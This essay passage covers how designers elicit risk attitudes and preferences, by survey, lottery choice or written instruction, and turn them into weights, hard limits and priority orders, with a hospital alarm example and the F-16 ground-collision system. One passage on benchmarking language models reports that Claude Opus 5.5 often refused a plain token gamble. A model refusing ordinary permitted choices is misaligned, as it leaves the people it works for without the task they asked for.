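Few people can name such a figure immediately, so economists often infer it from a list of choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a list by Holt and Laury (2002) with ten rows, each offering a safe option and a risky one. The safe option pays $2.00 or $1.60, the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10, and the chance of the higher payment rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person picks the safe option four times and then switches to the risky one. In Holt and Laury's studies, between 56% and 81% of people were risk-averse and switched later,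 while 6% to 15% were risk-seeking and switched earlier. The list is tiring to complete, and its order and range may influence the answers. Asking people to pick one favourite from a short menu of gambles is easier but gives a cruder measure.

For conditional value at risk, the designers can ask what share of bad cases she wants to guard against and what average loss she would tolerate in them. For a cap, they can ask what the highest probability of a breach is that she would accept. Most people have little feel for the difference between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, so it helps to turn the probability into a frequency. If the hospital gets 20 alarms a week, or about 1,000 a year, a cap of one in 1,000 allows roughly one breach a year, and policy B would produce about ten.

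### One alarm or a thousand

Over 1,000 alarms, the chance that policy B leads to at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^1000, which is more than 99.99%. A person who accepted a 1% risk for one alarm may not have realised that this made a breach almost certain over the year.

Repetition also strengthens the case for policy B. Over 1,000 alarms, its expected total is 8,950 minutes, against 10,000 for policy A, and if the alarms are independent, there is about a 79% chance that B's total will be lower. Over 10,000 alarms, that chance is above 99%. The head of IT could reasonably refuse policy B for one alarm and accept it for a year's worth, or do the reverse. If ten breaches a year would horrify her, 400 minutes was probably too low a value for a breach, or perhaps the tenth breach would do more harm than the first. The designers can't infer her view of the repeated policy from her answer about a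 single alarm, so they need to ask about the policy at the scale it will run.

*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) gives an example in which the right amount of caution seems to depend on the number of cases. A rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Thoma expects many people to choose the certain rescue, and doesn't consider that irrational or immoral. But over a hundred such cases, a rule of always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while a rule of always gambling saves 150 on average. The chance that gambling saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%, so insisting on the certain rescue at that scale looks unreasonably cautious.

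Thoma assumes that the cases are independent, but copies of the same program can all fail together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that policy B's quick check has a flaw that lets intruders through on all 1,000 alarms, and that otherwise it always works. The expected total is still 8,950 minutes, but it now combines a 99% chance of losing 5,000 with a 1% chance of losing 400,000, so repetition does not reduce the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite flash crashes in financial markets as an example of what can happen when automated systems are fast, numerous and correlated.

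### What the cadets chose

Bell, Engel and colleagues (2018), in *Risk preferences in future military leaders*, give designers some reason to doubt that an operator's own attitude to risk will suit the job. They surveyed more than 1,000 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, nearly all of whom later became officers. The questions, most of them hypothetical, covered lotteries, savings, health, everyday habits and decisions about other people's lives.

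The cadets were risk-averse on average. On a scale from −1 (risk-averse) to +1 (risk-seeking), they scored −0.29 when choosing between a certain sum and a coin toss, and −0.90 when saying how much they would pay for a lottery ticket. In another question, they chose a route for a convoy of 60 soldiers. On one route, 40 would certainly die. On the other, there was a 33% chance that nobody would die and a 67% chance that everyone would. Only 36% took the gamble, although the expected number of deaths was almost the same.

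Bell and colleagues suggest that officers may need to watch for a "wedge" between their innate preferences and the needs of the situation, particularly in roles where willingness to take risks is critical. The survey measured officers' preferences but not how much risk any real situation called for, so it can't show that such a wedge exists. The concern is still reasonable, and it matters to a designer because a system that copied a cautious officer would carry any such mismatch into every decision it made.

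The designers also could not have learned a cadet's attitude to casualties from questions about money. The correlation between the coin-toss and convoy answers was 0.004. Only eight of the 55 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.10, positive or negative. Bell and colleagues conclude that standard lottery questions may not predict military decisions well.

The wording probably had a large effect, though this is an inference because Bell and colleagues do not report that effect separately. The survey included a similar question about a disease outbreak, and each cadet saw one of the two questions in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of lives lost. If cadets had applied the same attitude to both, their answers should have tended to agree, but the correlation was −0.16. A statistical model that included the version of the survey accounted for 30% of the variation in the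 convoy answers and 21% in the disease answers, but no more than 6% in any other measure. As with comparisons, a designer can check for a wording effect by asking the question both ways.

### Answers that no utility function fits

Some common answers conflict with expected utility even when the wording stays the same. The best-known example is the *Allais pattern*, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

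Both choices seem sensible, but they involve the same exchange. In each pair, switching from the first option to the second trades an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The outcome in the remaining 89% of cases is the same for both options, $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Someone maximising expected utility would therefore make the exchange both times or neither time, whatever value they put on the money.

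Several theories allow for such choices. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* starts from the worst outcome and discounts the chance of doing better, for example by squaring it. Policy B's worst outcome is a loss of 400 minutes, with a 99% chance of losing 395 minutes less. Squaring 0.99 gives about 0.98, so policy B counts as a loss of 400 − 0.98 × 395, or about 13 minutes, which is worse than policy A's 10. *Cumulative prospect theory*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes people who give too much weight to small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains.

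In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software ignores this. Their simulated robot had to move among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. In each scene, they simulated each of the robot's seven possible moves 50 times and recorded five features of the results, including progress, distance from pedestrians and collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of moves. Some followed expected utility, and others followed prospect theory with typical or exaggerated settings. One learning program assumed expected utility, while another estimated the prospect theory settings along with the trade-off weights. Both used the choice model from the previous section.

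Each program did better with the users who matched its assumptions. When users followed prospect theory, the program that assumed expected utility kept choosing worse moves even as it received more comparisons. When users followed expected utility, the extra settings in the program that assumed prospect theory only made learning less efficient. The users were simulated, so these preliminary results show how assuming the wrong model hurts performance but not which model describes real users.

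The error could be large at the hospital. With the typical settings, a person treats a 1% chance as about 6% to 8%. If the head of IT treats policy B's 1% as 6%, she will find the policy as bad as a certain loss of about 29 minutes. Software that used the true probability would then calculate that she considers a breach as bad as losing 2,400 minutes, when she considers it as bad as losing 400.

Even if the software separates the two correctly, someone has to decide whether the system should copy her way of treating small probabilities. That depends on whether her approach is a preference or a mistake, and economists disagree about which it is. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, found similar patterns in tasks without any risk, where people valued, say, a guaranteed payment of 10% of $25. He attributes much of the behaviour to mistakes people make when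 problems are complex. Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reply that 75% of his participants made errors on comprehension questions. The rest largely valued the riskless payments correctly but still treated lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. Oprea disputes their analysis.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting mistakes in experiments with more than 4,000 people. A test like Oprea's classified risk aversion over small stakes as a mistake. A test using people's confidence in their own choices suggested that people made a mistake when they were not risk-averse. When participants understood that the riskless tasks involved no risk, most of the resemblance to risky choices disappeared. These results support treating caution as a genuine preference, but designers still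 cannot reliably tell whether a particular answer reflects one. The best they can do is explain the consequences in plain frequencies and ask whether the person stands by her choice.

### Imaginary stakes and plain questions

People may also understate their caution when they answer hypothetical questions. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Holt and Laury found that people took fewer risks with real money than with imaginary money, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. In a 1980 study, farmers in India also became more cautious as the real payoffs rose, in some cases above a month's income. The hospital can't arrange a real breach to see how its head of IT reacts, so it should probably treat her answers as a lower bound on her caution.

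Asking people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 is much simpler than using lotteries and may work better. The Center for Adaptive Rationality's *How People Know Their Risk Preferences* reports that such ratings are more stable than choices between laboratory lotteries and better predict real risk-taking. When people in Germany were asked to explain their ratings, they recalled things they had done, such as changing jobs or getting divorced, and other people could estimate the ratings from these explanations.

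Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore recommend sorting users into a few broad classes. In their example, a travel agent program would have users who answer 0 or 1 arrive at the airport six hours before an international flight, and users who answer 9 or 10 arrive one hour before. The program could then adjust its travel plans to each user without assuming that someone who accepts risk in travel would also accept it with her health.

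This seems a sensible way to set up a travel assistant, but the hospital could not tell from a rating of 3 whether an average loss of 84 minutes in the worst 5% of cases is acceptable. A more basic limitation is that, judging by their explanations, people mostly thought of familiar risks that they had chosen and could control, which are very different from a rare breach that harms other people. They almost never thought of dreadful risks such as nuclear war.

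### Whose attitude should an agent follow?

An AI agent will have a risk attitude even if nobody chooses one for it. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, which is risk-averse. The newer GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which is risk-neutral on the paper's scale. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other leading models and more sensitive to how the researchers presented the choice, while Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that some models also have stable attitudes in drone navigation, medical triage and investing. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, so we can't infer from their results how a model would treat a 1% chance of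 disaster. But an agent that always maximised expected value would choose policy B.

In work for the research group Rethink Priorities, funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two alternatives. A *proxy agent* copies its user's attitude to risk because it acts as the user's representative. An *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude set by its developer, and users pick from a menu. Pension providers already offer a similar choice. In one example covering 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one returned 10.0% with a maximum loss of 44%. Customers can compare these records without answering questions about lotteries.

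The case for copying is strongest when people care about the risk itself as well as the result. Suppose a financial adviser secretly bets your retirement savings and wins. The adviser has still harmed you if you mind having someone gamble with your savings, but not if you care only about the money. An assistant that writes emails in your name should also behave roughly as you would, or it will misrepresent you.

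Even a system that acts as its user's proxy needs limits on the risks it takes. A car should not drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit just because its owner enjoys risk. It might also speed for an owner who is very cautious about being late, so a record that someone is "risk-averse" needs to include what they want to avoid. Developers can block unreasonable settings, and Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have a duty of care to do so.

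When an agent doesn't know its user's attitude to risk, Buchak proposes that it assume the most cautious one that is still reasonable. If your car's seatbelts are broken, you need your passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but you don't need their permission to be late because you were fixing the belts. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution also harms people by depriving them of a chance at something better, and that treating this harm as less serious already assumes a risk-averse view. In the hospital, a program that is cautious about breaches also takes more risks with drug charts, so someone has to decide which danger matters more before telling it to "be cautious".

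Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the menu because they think measurements of individual attitudes are too unreliable to copy closely, and that limits protect users, developers and the public. The conclusion suits developers, who would keep more control, but the evidence that people's answers are unreliable supports it. As with other selectable profiles, I would still make an exception for decisions that affect almost nobody but the user.

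Thoma argues that how much risk the system should accept depends on whose decision it is making. If it acts for an individual user, it may need to be as cautious as that user, even though many cautious systems together will almost certainly cause more harm than risk-neutral ones. If it acts for a designer or regulator who controls thousands of decisions, Thoma thinks it should be risk-neutral in each. The drawback is that companies or governments then impose choices in areas where people used to decide for themselves, and users have to live with outcomes they would not have chosen. Thoma argues that the system can't act for both the user and the designer or regulator when their attitudes to risk favor different actions.

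At the hospital, the people who gain from a risk may not be those who bear it. Policy B saves the wards five minutes on most alarms, but patients suffer if their records leak. Expected loss adds up these effects regardless of who bears them. Thoma notes that it also treats harming one particular person for certain the same as tossing a fair coin to decide which of two people to harm, although the coin seems fairer. The hospital's board could cap the yearly chance that any one patient's records leak, and let the head of IT choose among the policies that stay below the cap.

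## Telling a system what you want or showing it by your choices

If the hospital's defence program were an AI agent, the head of IT could skip most of these questions and write a paragraph telling it to protect patient records first, but not to disturb the wards unnecessarily. People already instruct AI agents this way. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that vague instructions leave the agent more discretion over how to do the job.

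She could also give the program last year's alarms and what she did about each. What people do can differ greatly from what they say they want, as in the earlier example of a memo that put records first while suspicious servers ran until evening. Whoever builds the program then has to decide how much to trust each.

### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared telling a system what you want with showing it by your choices. Their motivating example is a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. Their experiment used lotteries and recruited 267 American adults online.

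Each person first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Two of the pairs were easy, five were hard because neither lottery was obviously better, and six tested for the Allais pattern and similar effects. People then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, and they could look back at their choices as they wrote. They had to stay on that page for at least a minute. The instructions averaged 239 characters, or two or three short sentences.

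Participants then made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing these would be the test. For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5, giving one the person's first 13 choices and the other only the prompt the person had written. Both agents tried to predict the new choices. A bonus payment could depend on what either agent picked, so people had a reason to write a useful prompt.

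| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The agent given no information about the person's preferences still got 65% right, presumably because many people prefer the same lotteries. The prompt raised that by 6 percentage points and the choices raised it by 9. The 3-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question in 13. Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the hard or Allais-type questions.

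Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. The AI-written prompts partly support this, since they did about as well as the choices themselves. They were also more than six times as long as the prompts people wrote, and used "expected" and "value" far more often, while people tended to write "highest" and "chance". But the AI wrote them from the person's own 13 choices, so this doesn't show that the choices are unnecessary. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than the ones people had written.

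The choices worked better for 46% of people and the prompt for 28%, with a tie for the rest. One question is worth nearly 8 points of a person's score, so some of these differences must be due to luck. But people who never showed an Allais-type pattern had no significant gap between their two agents, probably because someone who follows a simple rule can write it down. The advantage of choices was about 6 points larger for people who showed the pattern at every opportunity than for those who never did.

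People were poor judges of which agent suited them. Ellis and Huang asked everyone to pick one of the two to act on their behalf. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. The head of IT's confidence in her own paragraph is therefore weak evidence that it will work.

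All of this supports collecting a few well-chosen decisions from a person before relying on her written instructions, but it is much weaker support for ignoring the instructions. The lotteries were for small sums and affected nobody else, and the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. The scoring also favoured agents that learned from choices, because it treated whatever the person chose the second time as correct. If someone made the same mistake in both rounds, an agent that copied it gained a point, while an agent that followed her considered instructions would have lost one.

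### How well people brief an agent

Instructions can fail because people misjudge what drives their own decisions. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which they would rather have an AI help them draft. Participants later ranked four considerations by importance. They put urgency first, but it had no measurable relation to their choices. Only the effort needed to write the reply was clearly related to what they chose.

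A simple rule that weighted the considerations by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights based on people's behaviour predicted 61.3%. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which seems too strong because people had hardly overlooked effort. Its average rank was 2.18, against 2.06 for urgency.

A written request can also rule out options the person would accept. A traveller might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8, but accept a lower-rated one at half the price once she sees it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, built travel requests that each left out one such trade-off. A planning program that followed the original request succeeded 12% of the time in finding a plan the user would accept. When the researchers added the missing trade-off, the figure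 rose to 55%.

AI agents then tried to improve the requests, using at most ten answers or reactions from the user. The agents mostly asked about preferences, and even the best recovered only about a third of the acceptable plans. Showing the user concrete plans worked better than asking. It raised a combined score for admitting good plans and excluding bad ones by 9.7 points out of 100. The users were simulated, but 20 real people who judged some of the plans agreed with the simulation 76% of the time. Every request was designed to omit a trade-off, so the study can't show how common such omissions are in practice.

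In both studies, people differed in what they wanted. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra instead gave everyone the same goal, so that differences in the results would mainly reflect how people wrote their instructions. Participants instructed agents to haggle over a used Toyota, as both buyer and seller, and earned more if their agents got better prices. They could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them.

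When people wrote instructions for AI agents to negotiate for them, the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated themselves. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about who had written their instructions. Imas and colleagues call the ability to brief an agent well "machine fluency", and they found that a better AI model made little difference to the pattern. People can also misjudge what to write. According to MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse in a 2025 negotiation contest, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best.

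Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests the opposite. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each, and their agents then traded the employees' belongings without consulting them again. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on whether items sold or for how much, after Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices. A stronger model, however, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12, and people with the weaker model rated their deals as just as fair.

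The participants were a small group of volunteers from an AI company trading with coworkers, so the result doesn't refute Imas and colleagues. It does suggest that some parts of an instruction matter more than others, since a seller's asking price seems to have affected the outcome while her preferred tone didn't.

After a short interview, one agent in the trial correctly guessed an employee's taste and bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A record of his past purchases would have led it to the same choice. To prevent this, he would have needed to tell the agent explicitly that he didn't want a second one.

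### What a record of choices leaves out

A record of choices includes the bad ones, like the approvals that tired users of coding agents give without much thought. The head of IT may have left servers running because her predecessor did, or because the alarm came ten minutes before a meeting. A program trained on her record would learn these choices as if they reflected what she wanted.

A person may also want to follow a rule that her choices don't reveal. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people whether they wanted certain rules to make lottery choices for them. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get A rather than C. People said yes to rules like this about 85% of the time, and to deliberately perverse versions about 10% of the time. Yet people who had asked for a rule broke it in their own choices about as often as people who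 had declined it, so someone who saw only the choices could not have told the two groups apart.

Instructions can also cover situations that haven't come up. Suppose no alarm has ever involved the server that runs the monitors in the operating theatres. A program learning from last year's record would have to extrapolate from decisions about the payroll server and the canteen menu. The head of IT can tell it in one sentence never to isolate the theatre server during surgery. Ellis and Huang's experiment could not measure this advantage because the new lotteries were so similar to the old ones.

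Words are also easier for other people to examine. The hospital's board can read that sentence and object to it, which it could hardly do with 1,000 logged decisions. But a sentence needs interpreting, and "don't disturb the wards over nothing" could mean a threshold of 1% or 20%.

Giving the agent both sources does not remove the problem. In about a quarter of the cases Ellis and Huang studied, a person's prompt and choices pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, an agent given both followed the prompt 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4. If a hospital supplied both and did nothing more, its choice of AI supplier would determine which counts for more, probably without the hospital knowing it.

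### Putting the two side by side

The person is better placed to settle such conflicts, if someone shows them to her in time. She first writes down what she wants, then decides a set of test cases without rereading it, so that she doesn't just match her choices to it. The designers find the cases where her choices conflict with what she wrote, show her both, and let her change either one.

Suppose the head of IT writes that the program should isolate a server whenever the chance of a breach is 2% or more. With a 20-minute outage, that implies a *B* of 1,000, which is within the board's limits. She then works through a dozen cases, and three of her choices conflict with her rule.

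| Test case | Her rule | Her choice | What she does when she sees both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% chance of a breach, drug-chart server, 10 a.m. | Isolate | Wait | Changes the rule |
| 5% chance, research server, 2 a.m. | Isolate | Wait | Changes the choice |
| 2% chance, payroll server, payday | Isolate | Wait | Leaves both as they are |

In the first case, she realises that an outage during the morning drug round is about three times as bad as one at night, so it counts as 60 minutes. With a *B* of 1,000, the threshold for that server in the morning should be 6%. In the second case, she hadn't known that the research server holds copies of patient records. The designers would have been wrong to always trust either her words or her choices.

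Because the cases are invented, they can include situations that have never happened, such as the one with the theatre server. Most of the cases should be close calls, because easy questions taught Ellis and Huang's agent little about a person and would rarely expose a conflict here either.

Economists have tried similar procedures on lottery choices. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed people choices that were inconsistent with the standard theory, broke the inconsistency into simple steps, and let them reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck used real money and rules that people had chosen for themselves. When a choice broke one of those rules, people changed the choice 47% of the time and gave up the rule 13% of the time. They left the conflict unresolved in just over a third of cases.

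Later studies make this a doubtful reason to treat the choice as the mistake. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and checked whether people corrected their choices to fit a sensible rule more often than to fit its perverse opposite. People did so reliably for only two of the six rules. In a new test of one of those two rules with 451 people, the effect appeared again but was smaller.

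The same test also showed that endorsing a rule in the abstract can mean little. In it, 78% of participants endorsed the rule that someone who picks A from options A, B and C should still pick A over B when C is removed. But 51% endorsed the opposite rule, so at least 29% must have endorsed both.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) dropped the perverse rules, used more neutral wording and let people revisit all their choices, including those that involved no conflict. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and ended up rejecting the rule. These people may have had good reasons, such as wanting to avoid the regret of seeing what the other lottery would have paid.

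The screen that shows the head of IT where her rule and her choices conflict should not suggest which is wrong. It should also include some cases where they agree, or she may take the exercise as a list of errors to correct. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people often can't see a conflict with a complicated rule even when shown one, which is a reason to show one case at a time and spell out its consequences in minutes and breaches.

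*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), which drew lessons from helping people describe the feeds they wanted, recommends offering examples and contrasts, because people partly form their preferences as they answer. For the same reason, it warns that suggestions influence what people end up wanting, and advises presenting them as provisional. Designers will be tempted to help by proposing a new rule, such as the 6% threshold, and the head of IT should be able to reject it as easily as accept it.

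The payroll server still needs a setting, because the program can't leave a conflict unresolved at 2% on payday. If she can't decide, the designers should record the disagreement and pass it to the board, which at least makes someone responsible for the setting. They should also withhold a few test cases from her until she has finished revising. None of these experiments tested the full procedure on people who run a fast system, so her decisions on the withheld cases are the best available evidence of whether the new rule describes what she wants better than the old one did.

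## Turning preferences into weights, limits and priority orders

The head of IT has given the designers several kinds of answer. She thinks a breach is as bad as 1,000 minutes of outage, she never wants the program to isolate the theatre server during surgery, and she says protecting records comes before sparing the wards. The designers have to turn each answer into a precise rule, and the kind of rule they choose can matter as much as the numbers in it.

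A *weighted sum*, such as the rule based on *B*, multiplies each attribute by its trade-off weight and adds the results, so a large enough gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another. A *hard limit* is a condition the system must not break, whatever the gain, such as the ban on isolating the theatre server. A *priority order* ranks the aims, and a lower aim counts only once the system has met the higher ones. "Records before wards" sounds like a priority order, although the head of IT may not mean it that strictly.

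### The balanced option that no weights choose

Suppose the program has three possible responses to an attack, each scored from 0 to 1 on security and on availability. Response A scores (1, 0), response B scores (0, 1) and response C scores (0.45, 0.45). Many people would choose C, because A and B each give up one aim completely.

A weighted sum can never choose C. If the weight on security is *w* and the weight on availability is 1 − *w*, then A scores *w*, B scores 1 − *w* and C always scores 0.45. Since *w* and 1 − *w* add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so either A or B always beats C. Asking the head of IT more questions to pin down *w* would not help. Requiring at least 0.4 on each attribute would select C, because A and B each fall short on one.

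On a graph, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum can only select options on or above that line. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study of simulated network attacks in which weighted sums missed some of the best policies for this reason. That study also tried *Chebyshev scaling*, which judges an option by its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. By this measure, with equal weights, C wins because it falls short by 0.55 on each attribute, while A and B each fall short by 1 on one attribute.

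Rejecting C, as the weighted sum does, is right for someone who cares only about the yearly average. If the program used A in half of its incidents and B in the other half, it would average 0.5 on both attributes, which is better than C. But nurses who have no drug charts today gain little from having them during the next attack, so people who want some of both attributes in every incident need a limit or something like Chebyshev scaling.

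### When limits clash and priorities go too far

If the designers raised both limits from 0.4 to 0.5, all three responses would break at least one of them and the program would have no permitted option. Two sensible rules could cause the same problem at the hospital. Suppose the program must never leave a server connected when the chance of a breach is above 5%, and must never isolate the theatre server during surgery. If an alarm puts the chance at 8% during an operation, the program has to break one of the rules, because waiting leaves the server connected. Unless the designers have said which rule takes priority, the outcome may depend on which check a programmer wrote first.

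Designers can look for such clashes beforehand by checking the combinations of server, time of day and breach probability. They can also rank the limits. They should avoid limits that no action can satisfy, such as "never allow a breach", because every response leaves some chance of one. A 5% limit also rules out a breach probability of 5.1% but allows 4.9%, and it makes 0.1% and 4.9% equally acceptable, so the program still needs a way to choose among the permitted options.

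A priority order always gives an answer, but a trivial gain on the first aim can outweigh any loss on the second. Suppose one response leaves a 1% chance of a breach and causes no outage, while another leaves a 0.99% chance and takes the wards offline for six hours. Under a strict order that puts records first, the system chooses the second response. With the head of IT's *B* of 1,000, the 0.01-percentage-point reduction in breach risk is worth a tenth of a minute of downtime.

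One apparent remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but then the choices can go round in a circle. Suppose the program ignores differences of less than half a percentage point and has these options:

| Response | Chance of a breach | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | 1.0% | 60 minutes |
| Partial isolation | 1.4% | 40 minutes |
| Monitoring | 1.8% | 20 minutes |

Partial isolation beats full isolation because the two count as tied on security and partial isolation causes less outage. Monitoring beats partial isolation for the same reason. But full isolation beats monitoring, because their 0.8-point difference in security is too big to count as a tie.

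It is safer to set a target for the first aim, such as at most a 1.5% chance of a breach, and let the program minimise outage among the responses that meet it. Here it would choose partial isolation. If no response met the target, the program would choose the one with the lowest chance of a breach.

Weights suit ordinary trade-offs, where more of one thing compensates for less of another. Limits suit laws, promises and the few harms that no gain would justify. A priority order makes sense when pursuing the lower aim would be pointless or dangerous until the system has met the higher one. The hospital probably needs all three: a ban for the theatre server, *B* for most other alarms, and a priority order to determine which limit gives way when two conflict.

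### A fighter aircraft that puts avoiding the ground last

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter shows a priority order in use. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out after a hard turn drained the blood from their heads. A pilot who passes out this way is incapacitated for about 28 seconds in total (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025, *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*). An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so Auto GCAS takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and hands the aircraft back.

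*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's three requirements in order of priority. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, second not impede the mission, and third avoid collisions with the ground, even though avoiding them is its purpose.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to open-source collision avoidance software for small aircraft, explains when and why the software does not act. If the software cannot verify its orientation sensors' readings, it switches itself off, because a wrong reading could make it steer the aircraft into the ground. If it cannot confirm that a collision is imminent, it does nothing, because pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering and so lose its protection.

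Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to ignore earlier warning systems, or switched them off, because so many of the warnings were needless. Flying into the ground was then the US Air Force's leading cause of lost aircraft.

If this order were applied strictly, however, a system that never took control would meet the top two requirements, because it would do no harm and never impede a pilot, but it would prevent no crashes. The ranking works only if the designers decide how much interference is acceptable, so that the system can meet the second requirement and still act on the third. They therefore needed a measurable definition of a nuisance.

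### How pilots' complaints became a number

To get one, test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues describe the method as combining revealed and stated preferences, because the pilots' actions supplied the measurement and their ratings helped to catch mistakes.

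Earlier efforts measured height above the ground. This programme measured time, and its engineers called the interval a *nuisance budget*. It starts when pilots would no longer find an automatic recovery premature, and ends at the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. If pilots typically pull up with 1.5 seconds left, they will find it reasonable for a system to take over with one second left, but will feel it is interfering if it takes over with four seconds left.

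The pilots also wanted the recovery to be aggressive. A gentle pull-up has to begin earlier, and a pilot who could have waited and pulled harder will see it as unnecessary. Altunkaya and Özkol express both conditions mathematically. The aircraft's clearance at its closest point to the ground must equal a preset buffer, and at least one control must stay at its permitted maximum until that point. In simulations, their design for an F-16 met these conditions and avoided the ground in 849 of 850 dives.

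FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* describes how the software for small aircraft decides when to act. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape now, looks up the highest ground around each point on that path and adds a safety buffer. An F-16 has enough thrust to rely on a single climbing escape, but small aircraft climb poorly and turn well, so their software considers a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It waits as long as at least one of these would still work. When the last workable escape is about to stop being possible, the software checks for faults and for signs that the aircraft is landing. If it finds neither, it flies that escape.

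The priority order is therefore a series of checks, each of which can stop the system from acting. The system does not use a score to weigh a faulty sensor against the chance of a crash. This suits a system whose failures could kill someone who was in no danger, but it means accepting some crashes the system might have prevented.

### What the test pilots trusted

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it protects them only if they are willing to leave it on. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots' trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. They also valued the reliability they had seen in tests, and that the system flew the same wings-level, 5-G pull-up they had learned in training. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as the takeover approaches, and the pilots said these helped them anticipate it.

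The same arrows could encourage risk, because a pilot who can see how close the system is to acting might fly lower than before and treat it as a combat tool. Its designers assumed that pilots would fly as they always had, and the interviews did not measure whether pilots changed how they flew. The fifteen people interviewed were test pilots who knew the system well, so they were not typical users. Two of the seven researchers worked for the Air Force, which had helped develop the system.

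The F-16 received the system in November 2014. According to figures that Altunkaya and Özkol cite, it had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019. FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16s fitted with it had no accidents of this type in more than eight years.

### Strong protection, too many interruptions

Small private aircraft have a much worse safety record than airliners, and the FAA has sponsored work on bringing ground collision avoidance to them. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a NASA version set up for the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, and measured protection and nuisance separately.

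The protection test used 64,493 simulated flights over part of southern California, with an autopilot that steered many of them towards the ground. The system activated 49,804 times, and the aircraft avoided crashing in 98.45% of those cases. Most of the crashes were in mountains, and many involved aircraft flying so slowly that they were close to stalling.

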